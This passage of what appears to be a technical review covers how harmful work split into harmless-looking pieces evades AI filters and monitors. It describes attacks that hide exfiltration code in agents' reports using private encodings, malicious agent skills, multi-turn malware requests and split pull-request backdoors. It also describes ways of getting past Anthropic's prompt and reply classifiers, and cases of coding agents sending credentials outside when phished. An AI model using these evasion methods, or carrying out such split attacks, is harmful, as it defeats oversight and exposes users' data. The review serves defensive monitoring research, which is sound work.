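In July 2026, Roblox said it planned to let reports capture a time sequence of the scene later that year. In August, Rezende described this as a working feature that records the last 20 seconds in 3D, including the positions of avatars, text and objects, and lets moderators view the scene from any angle. Roblox's own account doesn't mention 20 seconds or confirm that the feature has launched. Rezende was also wrong about the removed avatars, so this description needs confirmation.

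A recording of this kind wouldn't need much memory. With 30 avatars, ten records a second and 100 numbers to describe each pose, 20 seconds takes up about 2.4 megabytes before compression. Roblox told shareholders that it already had a 3D record of all avatar movement, which it described as training data for AI models that generate games. Deciding what a sequence means is harder. A 20-second window is long enough for a salute, but a player who slowly walks out the shape of a letter may need longer. Longer windows also contain more innocent events that a model could combine into something harmful.

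No other games company appears to have published a comparable account of live scene checks. LEGO Universe avoided the problem by hiding each build until a moderator approved it, which isn't possible when players share a scene as it changes. The closest parallel comes from Runway, which makes video generators. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes a Runway system that lets users watch a video while the model is still generating it. Runway sends frames to a fast filter during the stream, aiming to check them in under half a second, and stops the stream if the filter finds a problem. Before the user can download or share the video, a second check looks at all of it, because a frame that seems fine alone may be a problem in context.

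A game could use the same two stages, a quick check of single captures and then a slower check of recorded sequences. Runway's slower check happens before the video reaches anyone but the user who requested it. A game's would come too late for the players who were present, but it could still identify the player responsible and stop the same display from continuing in the next server.

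## Code split into fragments

A program does nothing until a computer joins its parts and runs them, so a filter placed just before then can check the whole program in time. A live game scene, by contrast, can do harm as soon as players see it.

Suppose three AI agents each write one function. One reads a file, another compresses text, and the third sends text to a web address. Many ordinary programs contain functions like these. But if a fourth agent combines the functions to read a file of saved passwords and send its contents to a stranger's address, the resulting program steals passwords. The fragments can also come from one agent at different steps, or from one chatbot over several messages.

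In September 2025, Google found malware, which it calls HONESTCUE, that gets part of its code from Google's own Gemini model. The malware sends Gemini a fixed request for a short program. Google considers the request unlikely to look malicious to anyone who doesn't know where it came from. HONESTCUE compiles the returned code in memory, where a scanner that reads only files on disk can't find it, and uses it to download and start more malware. Google believes that a single person or a small group was still testing the idea.

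Four kinds of check are available:

| Check | What the filter examines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Read each fragment | One function, file or message | It may look like any other |
| Track data from source to destination (taint tracking) | The route that data take, such as from a password file to an outgoing message | The route may be hidden |
| Read the joined program | All the fragments in their final order | The text may still be encoded |
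| Run the program in isolation | What it does on a sealed-off machine | It may behave differently there |

### Detection as the fragments become more ordinary

Hu and Wang compared the first three checks on a single attack, in which three agents' reports hide the pieces of a short program that sends stolen data to an outside address. Hu and Wang kept the program the same and changed only how the fragments carried it. These are some of the AUROC figures:

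| How the fragments carry the program | Taint tracking | Filter on single fragments | Check on joined fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 1.000 | 0.869 | 1.000 |
| Base64 mixed with words | 0.500 | 0.922 | 1.000 |
| Hexadecimal | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Half natural words | 0.500 | 0.633 | 1.000 |
| Ordinary sentences (locally benign) | 0.500 | 0.602 | 1.000 |

Base64 and hexadecimal are standard ways to write any data as plain characters, and long strings in either format stand out in a report. Taint tracking was perfect while it could follow the data's path and no better than guessing once it couldn't. The filter on single fragments lost most of its accuracy only when the fragments began to read like natural text. The check in the last column searched for a marker that Hu and Wang had planted in the fragments, so its result isn't evidence for a usable filter.

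Hu and Wang then tested a stronger third-party filter, the trained detector that comes with AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks that hide instructions in the text an agent reads. When they simply split an attack, the detector still reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84 on single fragments. The AUROC fell to about 0.50 when they also made the fragments locally benign. The detector then scored the attack fragments at 0.046 and harmless text at 0.049.

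Joining the fragments end to end didn't help, because the longer text was made of the same ordinary sentences. Checking whether the fragments could fit together, in some order, as one object restored detection, with an AUROC of 1.000. The perfect score suggests that the test attacks had an easily recognised structure. This check would probably do worse in practice, because honest work also produces parts that fit together, such as the numbered sections of a report.

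### A filter trained only on harmless traffic

Hu and Wang also built a filter trained only on harmless traffic, because a service rarely has examples of the next attack. The filter joins the agents' reports and measures seven properties of the combined text, such as the density of code-like words and symbols, and whether parts of it are valid Python. It flags combined text that differs from the harmless examples. They tested it on four versions of the attack, three with different labels on the fragments and one with no labels.

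The filter trained only on harmless traffic had a mean AUROC of 0.874, with little variation between versions of the attack. A filter that also learned from the other versions reached 1.000 on each version it hadn't seen. Most of the signal came from the density of code. Without that measurement, the first filter's mean AUROC fell to 0.465.

This filter had an AUROC of 0.874 but was weak at the thresholds that a service would use. It caught 25% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, and 6% at a rate of 1%. The fragments in this test also contained readable slices of Python, and a simple check for code in single fragments scored 1.000, so detecting the attacks didn't require joining the fragments. The experiment shows that a filter can find the program's structure in the joined text without a marker or examples of attacks, but not that this filter is better than reading each fragment.

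### Why seeing every fragment is not enough

Hu and Wang next ran the locally benign attack from start to finish 50 times on each of four open models. Without a filter, it succeeded in 58% of attempts on the weakest model and 100% on the two largest. Taint tracking and the filter on single fragments stopped none of these attacks. A filter built for the attacker's encoding decoded the joined fragments before they ran, and no attack succeeded.

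They also tested wider views without that knowledge on one of the models, setting each filter to a false positive rate of 5%:

| What the filter had | Attacks blocked, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| All the fragments, still encoded | 0 |
| All the fragments and a set of standard decoders | 0 |
| All the fragments and a language model guessing what they hid | 6 |
| The full record, judged by AgentDojo's detector | 10 |
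| The joined program, decoded with the known encoding | 50 |

The wider views failed because text in a private code can look harmless even when all of it is visible. In such a code, "quarterly" might stand for one character and "growth" for another, so three reports would read like dull business prose, both separately and end to end. A Base64 decoder finds nothing because the text contains no Base64. The language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, flagged 76% of the attacks as suspicious, but also 34% of the harmless cases. When asked to reconstruct the hidden content, it produced code-like guesses for both the attacks and the harmless cases. With a second encoding, taken from other researchers' published attack, the filters without the key again blocked none of 50 attacks, and the filter with the key blocked all of them.

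Hu and Wang present the filter that had the key as an upper limit on performance, because a real service wouldn't know the encoding in advance. But the program must be decoded before it can run, and a filter placed after the decoding could read the plain code without knowing how the attacker had hidden it. Hu and Wang's filter worked one step earlier, on the input to the agent that joined the fragments, so it had to do the decoding itself.

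The filter trained on harmless traffic had two clear failures. In one, its AUROC fell to 0.090, far worse than guessing, when the harmless cases included real code that used the same libraries as the attack. Ordinary code looked more like code than the scattered fragments did. This would make the filter useless on a coding service, where most harmless traffic is code. The filter with the key still scored 1.000 on the same cases.

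The other failure came when the fragments joined into a harmful instruction in plain language. A version of the filter that ignored formatting scored 0.406 on this instruction, compared with 0.956 on a program. A low score is expected from a filter that relies on the density of code, but it means the method can't be carried over to conversations or plans.

Most of these experiments used three fragments in a single session, and all the programs were variants of a single program that sends data out. Hu and Wang didn't test attackers who could freely adapt to the filters, although shuffling the fragments and adding up to five decoys did not defeat the filter with the key. The fragments were numbered, so they were easy to put back in order.

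In a smaller test with different numbers of fragments, the filter on single fragments had an AUROC of 0.000 for two, three and five fragments. This means every attack scored below every harmless case. Reversing the score would have separated them perfectly, so the limit on filters that look at single pieces did not apply. With ten fragments, the same filter caught 90% of the attacks without reversing the score.

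### Tracking data from source to destination

Taint tracking labels data when it enters a system and copies the label to anything computed from it. If labelled data reaches a sensitive operation, called a sink, the system can raise an alarm or stop the operation. To detect password theft, a designer would label the contents of the password file and treat outgoing messages as a sink. The designer could also detect hidden instructions by labelling web pages and emails and treating running code as a sink.

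In an ordinary program, the tracker can follow each value through the computer's memory. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) explains that this fails when a language model handles the data. A model may summarise a confidential note so that no phrase of the original survives. Text on a web page may lead an agent to use a different tool, even though none of that text appears in the agent's request. An agent may save a note in one session and use it days later, after an ordinary tracker has discarded the labels.

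The NeuroTaint system handles these cases separately. It compares the meaning of texts as well as their wording, and saves labels along with stored notes. To test whether a web page influenced a decision, it replaces the page with neutral text and checks whether the agent would still have used the same tool.

NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928 on 400 scenarios, compared with 0.522 for an earlier system called FIDES. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Cai and colleagues built the scenarios around the three kinds of flow that NeuroTaint tracks, which probably favours it. They excluded attacks that hide a message inside innocent-looking text, so the score doesn't apply to fragments like Hu and Wang's. NeuroTaint works on logs after the agent has acted, so it can identify a theft but not prevent it.

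Other systems enforce the labels while the agent works. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes CaMeL, which separates an agent's instructions from outside data and restricts how the data can influence what the agent does. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), existing methods add too much delay to be practical for agents that have to respond quickly.

Tracking is easier when the pieces are files that a filter can read before anything runs. Coding agents can install skills, which are packages of written instructions, settings and scripts. *MalSkills* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a malicious skill presented as a troubleshooting tool. Its instructions tell the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files, its settings add the user's cloud credentials to the bundle, and its script uploads the bundle. A filter can recognize the theft only by connecting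 the three files.

One filter lists the sensitive operations in each of a skill's files, maps which ones handle the same data, and has a language model judge the map. In a test on 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills, it caught 92% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. A Cisco scanner caught 96% but wrongly flagged 23%. Without the language model's judgement, the filter wrongly flagged 49% of the harmless skills, while removing its fixed patterns for suspicious data routes changed nothing. Tracing the data's route wasn't enough to identify malicious skills, because harmless ones also read credentials and contact servers.

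When the team scanned 150,108 skills from public collections, the filter flagged 620, and manual review confirmed that 400 of them were malicious. A false positive rate of 5% would have produced about 7,500 false alarms, so typical skills are apparently easier for the filter to clear than the popular ones in the test. The number of malicious skills the filter missed is unknown.

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) includes a class of attack that splits the work between a skill's instructions and its script, so that neither half has to look fully malicious alone. Guo and colleagues ran each generated skill in a sealed environment and kept it only if it did the intended harm. Ordinary code scanners examine the script, and filters for hidden instructions examine the instructions. The study found that no combination of the two recovered the relationship between the halves. Some of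 these tools also raised far too many false alarms, and the worst flagged 3,979 of 4,000 harmless skills.

### Malicious code requested over several turns

The same kind of splitting can happen within one conversation with a coding model. An attacker who wants a program that destroys someone's files might first ask how to list folders and then how to delete them. *MOCHA* (Wahed, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that includes 3,601 such conversations. For each one, a language model split a malicious task into up to five requests. The conversations cover 13 kinds of malware, including ransomware and programs that record keystrokes.

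Across MOCHA's two test sets, which also include requests that aren't split, the closed models refused between 13.0% and 54.5% of requests on average, and the open models between 2.5% and 49.0%. Splitting a task across a conversation, instead of making a single request, lowered GPT-4o's refusal rate by 45 percentage points and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's by 54. These models date from 2024, but the newer models in the DecompBench tests, which had no access to earlier instructions, also refused split tasks far less often than openly stated ones.

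The requests in MOCHA become more suspicious as a conversation goes on, and some of the later ones are openly malicious. A filter that reads only the latest message could catch those, though perhaps after the model had already supplied useful code. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 collections of malicious coding requests, also notes that MOCHA reports no measure of how well human checkers agreed.

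Wahed and colleagues trained nine open models on MOCHA's examples, which raised their refusal rates on its test sets by about 25 percentage points on average. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B rose from 49.0% to 79.8%. The models also refused more malicious requests from four other collections, and most did about as well as before on ordinary programming exercises. But those exercises are short, single requests, so they don't test whether the retrained models refuse honest people who build a backup tool or a security test over several messages.

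Refusals are also an incomplete measure for agents that work on existing files. *Breaking the Code* (2025) tested coding agents in an empty workspace, with one existing file, and with several. It measured both whether the agent complied and whether the resulting program ran. Agents complied more often when there was existing code, and with several files they could produce malicious programs that worked from end to end. They also often refused at first, then complied while planning and using tools. A filter that records only the first answer would therefore count some successful attacks as refusals.

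### Reviewing whole repositories

A repository holds all the files of a software project. Developers propose changes to it in pull requests, which a reviewer checks before adding them. An attacker can spread a security hole over several pull requests, but a reviewer with access to the whole repository can look at all the pieces.

Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *PRWeaver*, tested AI reviewers on 208 attacks of this kind in ten real projects. Each attack has two to eight parts, usually two or three. To confirm that the harm came from the combination, they removed each part in turn and checked that the project still worked but the attack did not. They then presented every attack in four ways. These are the shares of attacks that the reviewers detected when they checked one pull request at a time:

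| Model and reviewer | Whole attack in one request | One part per request | Parts merged with ordinary work | Parts separated by 16 ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 79% | 79% | 69% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 67% | 71% | 58% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 mini in Copilot | 64% | 65% | 54% | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Copilot | 61% | 62% | 51% | 56% |
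| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCodeReview | 56% | 60% | 46% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCodeReview | 42% | 47% | 29% | 34% |

Splitting an attack didn't make it harder to detect, and sometimes made it slightly easier. This is probably partly because each part weakens a safeguard, which can look suspicious on its own. Splitting also gave the reviewer several chances to catch the attack, since a single correct warning counted as a detection. The attacks were harder to detect when the attacker combined the parts with genuine improvements and wrote a description that explained both.

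Showing reviewers everything at once made them much worse at detecting attacks. With 24 ordinary pull requests mixed in, three reviewers detected 50% to 60% of attacks when they checked requests one at a time, but only 16% to 22% when they received the whole batch together. Access to the project's history still helped, since hiding it lowered detection by 4 to 11 percentage points in a test with 16 ordinary requests. Reviewers should therefore be able to look up earlier changes, but giving them a large batch of mostly irrelevant ones can make an attack harder to detect.

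One attack made two changes to a "trust this browser" feature so that a stolen login would keep working after the account's owner changed the password. The reviewer described both changes correctly but dismissed them as deliberate compromises between security and convenience. It had all the code it needed but didn't work out what the changes did together.

The study reports detection but no rate of false alarms on ordinary requests, so a reviewer that flags every request could score well. A reviewer may also block a harmful request by luck. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026), a Codex agent with free access to the repository reviewed three difficult cases twice each. It blocked the request in four of the six reviews but never identified the actual vulnerability. The sample is tiny, but it shows why testers should check the reviewer's reason for blocking a request as well as its decision.

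*MalTotal* (2026) describes a scanner that selects suspicious files for a language model to read, which reduced the cost of analysing 2,168 projects from $86 to $32. In a larger search, it reported 1,553 repositories as potentially malicious. Reviewers rejected 502 of these reports as false alarms and confirmed 564 previously unknown malicious repositories. However, selecting files one at a time could discard an innocent-looking settings file that contains something the attack needs, so the selection should also include files that a suspicious file reads or calls.

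### A checking procedure for code

This procedure is for a service that runs the joined program or controls the machine on which it runs.

1. **Assemble the program at the point of execution.** Place the filter between the component that joins or decodes the fragments and the one that runs them. Windows already has a mechanism like this, which Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware* describes. An application submits a script for scanning immediately before running it, when any layers of disguise have to be gone. Microsoft Office also records what a macro does and pauses it for a check before certain risky operations. Microsoft notes that AMSI doesn't support Python, the language of Hu and Wang's attack, so many agent systems would need their own version. A program can also create and run more code later, and the filter has to check that code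 too.

2. **Analyse the joined program.** Trace the route from sensitive files to network connections, and include settings and written instructions in the analysis. Then ask a language model what the program does and whether the user's task requires it. Give it the related changes together, without a long batch of unrelated ones. The typical false alarm is a legitimate tool that handles credentials, such as one that deploys a website. Requiring the model to name the data, the destination and the lines that connect them makes these alarms quicker to check.

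3. **Restrict what the program may do.** Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes two boundaries for its coding agent: one limits which folders it can read or change, and the other limits its network connections. Both matter for theft, which needs access to the data and a way to send them out. Asking the user to approve each action is a poor substitute, since Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of such requests. In a test that InfoQ (2026) reports, an employee deceived by a phishing attack gave Claude Code a plausible instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address, and it did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A network limit would have blocked the transfer however reasonable the instruction seemed. Many users don't have this protection. In its comparison of eleven coding agents, *Harness Engineering* (2026) lists Claude Code's isolation as optional, and *SideKernel*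 (2026) suggests, from anecdotal evidence, that most people who use coding agents run them without any.

4. **Run it in isolation and record what it does.** An ordinary container, a common way to separate programs on one computer, may not be enough. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) warns that containers share the core of the operating system, so one flaw there can let a program escape. It recommends adding a protective layer around that core or giving each program a small virtual machine. Put fake passwords in the test environment and flag any attempt to send them out, which should cause few false alarms because honest programs rarely have a reason to do so. A malicious program may recognise the test environment or wait for a certain date, so the limits on files and network connections should stay in place after it passes.

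## Conversations and agent tasks

A filter can check all the pieces of a program together just before the program runs. A conversation can't be checked this way, because each answer reaches the user, and each action of an agent takes effect, before the next request arrives. A monitor therefore has to judge the conversation repeatedly as it grows.

### How a sequential monitor works

A sequential monitor is usually a second language model that checks the work of the first as it proceeds. Its designer decides what it receives at each step, what question it answers, how often it runs and what score makes it intervene.

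In one version tested in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, the monitor runs at every new message, whether from the user, the agent or a tool, and receives the whole conversation up to that point. In the prompt, the researchers tell the monitor that the tasks may together serve some goal, and ask it for two or three sentences of reasoning and then a rating, from 1 to 10, of how malicious the overall intention is. They average five ratings, and the monitor ends the conversation if the average reaches the threshold. An agent usually says what it will do before it calls a tool, so a monitor that runs on that message can still prevent the action.

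One of the benchmark's test conversations, about a fictional company, runs to 72 messages. These are the main requests in outline, without the unrelated ones mixed in:

| Request | Read alone | Read with the earlier requests |
|---|---|---|
| Find the company's staff portal | Ordinary research | No earlier requests |
| Draft an email to staff from the IT department | Office work | Plausible for someone who works in IT |
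| Create an email account called "ITemp" | Harmless | Odd, since IT staff would already have an address |
| Send the email to employees | Routine | Probably impersonation |
| Save the replies in a spreadsheet | Clerical work | Probably collecting passwords |
| Log in to the portal with the saved details | Depends on whose details they are | Use of stolen passwords |
| Send the findings to an outside address | Could be a report to a client | Data theft |

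The purpose can first be inferred at the third request, and the fourth leads to the first action that is harmful in itself. The theft of financial data becomes clear only near the end, but a monitor doesn't need to identify that final goal to stop the work.

One high score is enough to stop a conversation, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of messages, as it does with the number of blocks. A designer should therefore set the threshold using the highest score in each harmless conversation, not the scores of single messages.

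### DecomposedHarm

The best-known test of such monitors is DecomposedHarm, a dataset that Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues first posted in June 2025 with *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. Its 4,634 tasks cover agent work, image generation and questions, and each has a version split into harmless-looking requests. The split versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average.

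The agent tasks were adapted from AgentHarm, an earlier collection of harmful tasks, and people checked how each one was split into requests. There are 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones with the same structure. A harmful task has three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven, and a label marks the request at which the harmful goal becomes achievable. In 82% of the harmful tasks, this is the last request.

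The monitor reads the requests received so far, estimates the probability that their purpose is harmful, and stops the work once the estimate crosses a threshold. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues tried several prompts, including a plain question, a list of harm categories and a set of worked examples. A small model with a carefully written prompt had a defence success rate of 93%. It outperformed larger or more specialised models such as o3-mini and Llama Guard 4, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%. Chen and colleagues concluded that defending against these attacks is "surprisingly easy".

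The 93% is hard to interpret without a false positive rate, especially since the scoring gives full credit for stopping a harmful task at its first request. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* reports one for a newer model, Gemma 4. With the plain question, recall on the agent tasks was 94% at a false positive rate of at most 10%. The model did much worse with the prompts that included worked examples. It gave 10% to 31% of harmless tasks the highest possible score, so any threshold low enough to flag harmful tasks would flag those harmless ones too.

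DecomposedHarm is also fairly easy because many of its individual steps look suspicious. In the same tests, a monitor that received only the agent's current message reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for one that received the whole history. The history helped on all nine models that ran both versions, but most of the signal was already in single messages. (Some of it may come from the test itself, since the model that wrote the agent's messages had been told the harmful goal.)

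A larger monitor isn't necessarily better. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) reports F1 scores on DecomposedHarm's test set of 0.940 for GPT-5-mini, 0.864 for the small open model Qwen3-8B and 0.844 for GPT-5.4.

### Unrelated requests mixed in

An attacker can try to hide the pattern by putting harmless requests between the harmful ones. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues combined this tactic with automated searches for wording that evades their monitors, and report that the monitors remained robust.

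*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* applied the same idea by adding a harmless request to each gap with a probability of 50%. This lengthened the average harmful conversation from 30 messages to 42. Recall fell by one to five percentage points with Gemma 4 and by two to five with Qwen3.6. The AUROC with Gemma 4 changed by at most 0.012.

So a moderate amount of padding barely helps the attacker. But in the tests, at most one harmless request separated consecutive harmful ones, and a patient attacker could add dozens.

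### Judging a reply together with its prompt

Even a single exchange can be harmful when neither the prompt nor the reply looks harmful without the other. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's original system, which used one filter for prompts and another for replies to screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two ways to get past separate filters on prompts and replies. An attacker could scatter small functions that return the words of a forbidden question through a codebase, then tell the model to reassemble the question and answer it. The attacker could also have the model reply in code words, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". The filter on replies then received what looked like a recipe, while the code words were explained in the prompt.

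These tricks can make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions without them, but only 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. The loss varied so much that attackers could probably find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate filters with one that checks the prompt and then the reply, a batch of words at a time, in the context of the conversation. This joint filter used more compute, so they added a lighter check to decide which exchanges need it. In the final version, the lighter check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model already computes as it writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter, and the system then combines the two scores.

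The probe has to score a reply before it is complete, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. If a harmful reply and a harmless one share the same opening, ordinary training would push the probe to score that opening as half harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the points where the probe is most confident of harm, so it can score an opening as harmless until something harmful follows. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens (words or parts of words) so that a single odd word doesn't stop a reply.

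| System | Computing cost, relative to separate filters | Serious breaches per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Joint filter | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Joint filter in two stages | 27.8% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger filter | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The savings are large, but the security gain is less certain because the testers found few breaches. They found 13 against the separate filters and two against the first joint filter, which faced about a third as many attempts. If the two setups were equally secure and attempts were independent, a result at least this favourable to the joint filter would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. A stronger reason to prefer a joint filter is that one that sees only replies can't decode words defined only in the prompt.

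Anthropic's filter refused 0.05% of queries in a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with the 0.38% reported for the original system, but their own version of the separate filters refused only 0.073%. Even if every refusal was a mistake, the filter stopped only about one harmless query in 2,000. That is far lower than the 10% at which researchers have tested monitors on DecomposedHarm. But Anthropic's filter is built for a much narrower task, and the tests didn't measure whether it detects a harmful task split into requests that each get a harmless answer.

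### What to show the monitor and what to ask

Showing the monitor the whole history leaves nothing out, but it has to read the early messages again at every step. For N messages of equal length, it reads

1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1)/2

messages in total, which is 465 for a conversation of 30 messages and 1,830 for one of 60. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the reading, although reusing stored computations reduces the cost.

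An extract of the history is shorter than the full text. *Defensive M2S* (2026) keeps only the user's messages, on the grounds that they carry most of the intent while the replies mainly add length. This suits DecomposedHarm, but it would remove a coded reply or the step where an agent obeys an instruction hidden in a web page. Another method uses one model to select quotations from the history and a second to score only those quotations and the original task. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, this method did about as well as the full history on split tasks (an AUROC of 0.953 against 0.960) and needed two model calls per agent message.

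The wording of the question matters more. A monitor can rate the intention behind the whole conversation, or rate only the agent's latest action, using the rest as context. On split tasks the two questions worked almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.960 and 0.952. On attacks that hide an instruction in a tool's output, the question about the conversation scored 0.521, hardly better than guessing, while the question about the action scored 0.985. The harmless conversations also contained the hidden instruction, but the agent ignored it, so only the agent's behaviour distinguished the two groups.

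Rating the conversation also penalises refusals. When an agent declined to continue a harmful task, most models that judged the overall intention rated the refusal between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10, because it confirmed what the user wanted. Asking about the latest action is therefore the better default for agents. Running the monitor only on the agent's messages then loses little, as long as it runs before the tool does. Also checking the user's messages can raise an alarm one step earlier, but it stops requests that the agent would have refused.

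Asking a monitor for long reasoning rarely improves detection enough to justify the extra output. With Qwen3.6 as the monitor, it made the output 38 to 113 times as long and slightly lowered the AUROC with all four prompts tested. With Gemma 4, it made the output at least 49 times as long and raised the AUROC by at most 0.036. *PreAct-Bench* found a larger loss with Qwen3-30B, whose F1 fell from 0.796 to 0.588 when its reasoning mode was switched on. In missed cases, the monitor often reasoned about steps one at a time or accepted a procedure because it looked official.

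### Long histories and running summaries

The main technical objection to sequential monitors is that evidence is hard to find in a long history. AI code reviewers had this problem when they received a large batch of mostly ordinary changes, and an agent's work can run to hundreds of steps.

One response is to keep a running summary. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) describes a method called MAGE, in which a separate model updates a short security record before each action and a judge uses the record to assess that action. This avoids rereading everything and keeps irrelevant text away from the judge. But the model has to choose what to record before the rest of the task has happened, so it might leave out the request for an "ITemp" account.

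In *TRACE*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative that compresses the complete record into 16 sets of numbers, which a second model reads alongside the original text. On the LongSafety benchmark, MAGE's safety rate fell from 78% to 55% as the context grew, while the new method's fell from 79% to 76%. This supports keeping the original text available. However, Hong and colleagues ran the comparison themselves. Their method also compresses the record as a whole, so using it to stop a working agent would require repeatedly compressing the record as it grows.

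A monitor can also carry forward a set of numbers instead of a written summary. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, 2026) does this with a recurrent neural network, which updates its internal state after each turn. The network had an F1 of 0.84 on attacks spread over several turns, compared with 0.67 for two open filters. F1 depends on how many of the test conversations are harmful, so these scores don't show how many innocent users the monitor would stop.

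### Predicting where a conversation is heading

Some monitors try to detect a conversation's drift towards harm. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measure three things after each turn: how far the topic has moved from the opening request (S₁), how much sensitive information has accumulated (S₂), and whether the model is refusing less often (S₃). After rescaling, a simple version adds them up as

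risk = αS₁ + βS₂ + γS₃,

where the weights α, β and γ add up to 1.

The simple sum reached an AUROC of only about 0.60 on reworded test conversations. Such signals fail partly because harmless conversations also drift and accumulate facts. Some harmless test conversations about people like Marie Curie contained more recognisable names than the harmful ones about invented targets, which reversed the second signal.

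A trained version scored 0.919 on attacks written by people, but Qwen3Guard, an existing safety filter applied to the whole conversation, scored 0.997. The attacks and the harmless conversations came from different collections, so differences in style may have raised both scores.

Conversation length can produce even more misleading scores. Mishra and colleagues found that in CoSafe, an existing dataset, every harmful conversation had three user messages and every harmless one had one, so counting messages gave a perfect AUROC. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) likewise attribute most of their near-perfect scores in *PsychoPass* to the number of turns, though their method still did better than chance on the opening turns alone.

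*PreAct-Bench* is a harder test of prediction because it cuts records off before the first openly unethical step. In one example, an agent handling university admissions publishes criteria, changes their weights and discusses how applicants fit with particular staff. Each step is defensible, but together they prepare the agent to favour chosen candidates. The benchmark has 1,000 records, half of them ethical.

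Human annotators averaged an F1 of 0.907, though the researchers excluded those who scored below 0.3. GPT-5.4 scored 0.815. The smallest Qwen3Guard, which did well in Mishra and colleagues' test, scored 0.261, far below the 0.667 that a monitor would get by calling every record unethical. Apparently, a filter trained on visible harm can recognise it in a long conversation without being able to anticipate it from harmless preparation.

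### Innocent users with similar requests

A company's security team might ask an agent for most of the steps in the phishing example as part of an authorised test. If innocent and malicious users can have the same conversation, reading more of it won't help a filter tell them apart. Filters that check whole conversations therefore have the same limit as filters that check single pieces.

Measured false positive rates are a serious obstacle even when the conversations do differ. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* allowed a false positive rate of up to 10%. With a limit of 2%, Gemma 4 had no usable threshold in five of six combinations of three main monitors and two kinds of attack, because it gave too many harmless conversations the highest score. If 100 of a service's 100,000 daily tasks were harmful, a monitor with 95% recall and a 10% false positive rate would correctly stop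 95 tasks and wrongly stop 9,990.

Other monitors have also raised many false alarms. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), a language model that judged an agent's steps with three steps of context caught 22 of 38 harmful runs but also flagged 16 of 34 safe ones. The study's own monitor estimates the probability that a run will eventually break a rule, and raises an alarm when that probability reaches a threshold that the designer sets. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from widely used agent monitors were on safe runs. That share would be higher on a service where harmful runs are rarer than in the tests.

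Models also differ in which error they make more often. On *PreAct-Bench*, with harmful records weighted to make up 8% of the total, GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of the harmful records. Gemma 3 27B missed 14%, but about two thirds of its alarms were wrong.

The most practical reply to this objection is that an alarm doesn't have to end the conversation. Anthropic's probe can flag 5.5% of traffic because a second check then clears nearly all of it. An agent service could also run a second check after an alarm, and pause only before an action that is hard to undo, such as sending the email to staff. It could then ask for evidence from outside the conversation, such as confirmation from the company that it ordered the phishing test. Mishra and colleagues also suggest milder responses, including a warning, a log entry for later review or stricter rules for the rest of the session.

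## Requests spread over sessions, accounts and models

A monitor that reads only one conversation at a time cannot compare a user's requests across conversations. Designers of statistical databases faced a similar problem long before chatbots. Suppose a company lets researchers ask for salary totals but never for one person's salary. The totals for ten employees and for nine of them are each harmless alone, but subtracting one from the other gives the tenth person's salary.

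### Query auditing

*Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) explains that rejecting questions about small groups does not protect individuals, because the answers to two questions about large groups can together expose one person. An alternative is query auditing, in which the database's curator checks, before answering, whether the new answer would reveal a secret when combined with earlier ones.

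For totals of ordinary numbers, a computer can do this check quickly with standard algebra. The auditor writes each question as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every employee it includes. If adding, subtracting and scaling the rows can produce a row with a one for one employee and zeros for everyone else, the answers reveal that employee's salary.

The check takes much more computation when the secrets are yes-or-no facts, such as whether an employee has a certain illness. A count of three in a group of three exposes everyone in it, which the algebra for totals would miss. The auditor has to work out which combinations of yes and no fit all the answers so far, and 50 employees have about a million billion combinations. Shortcuts help in many cases, but *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning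 that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The auditor also has to check more than the latest few questions, because somebody could put innocent ones between those that matter.

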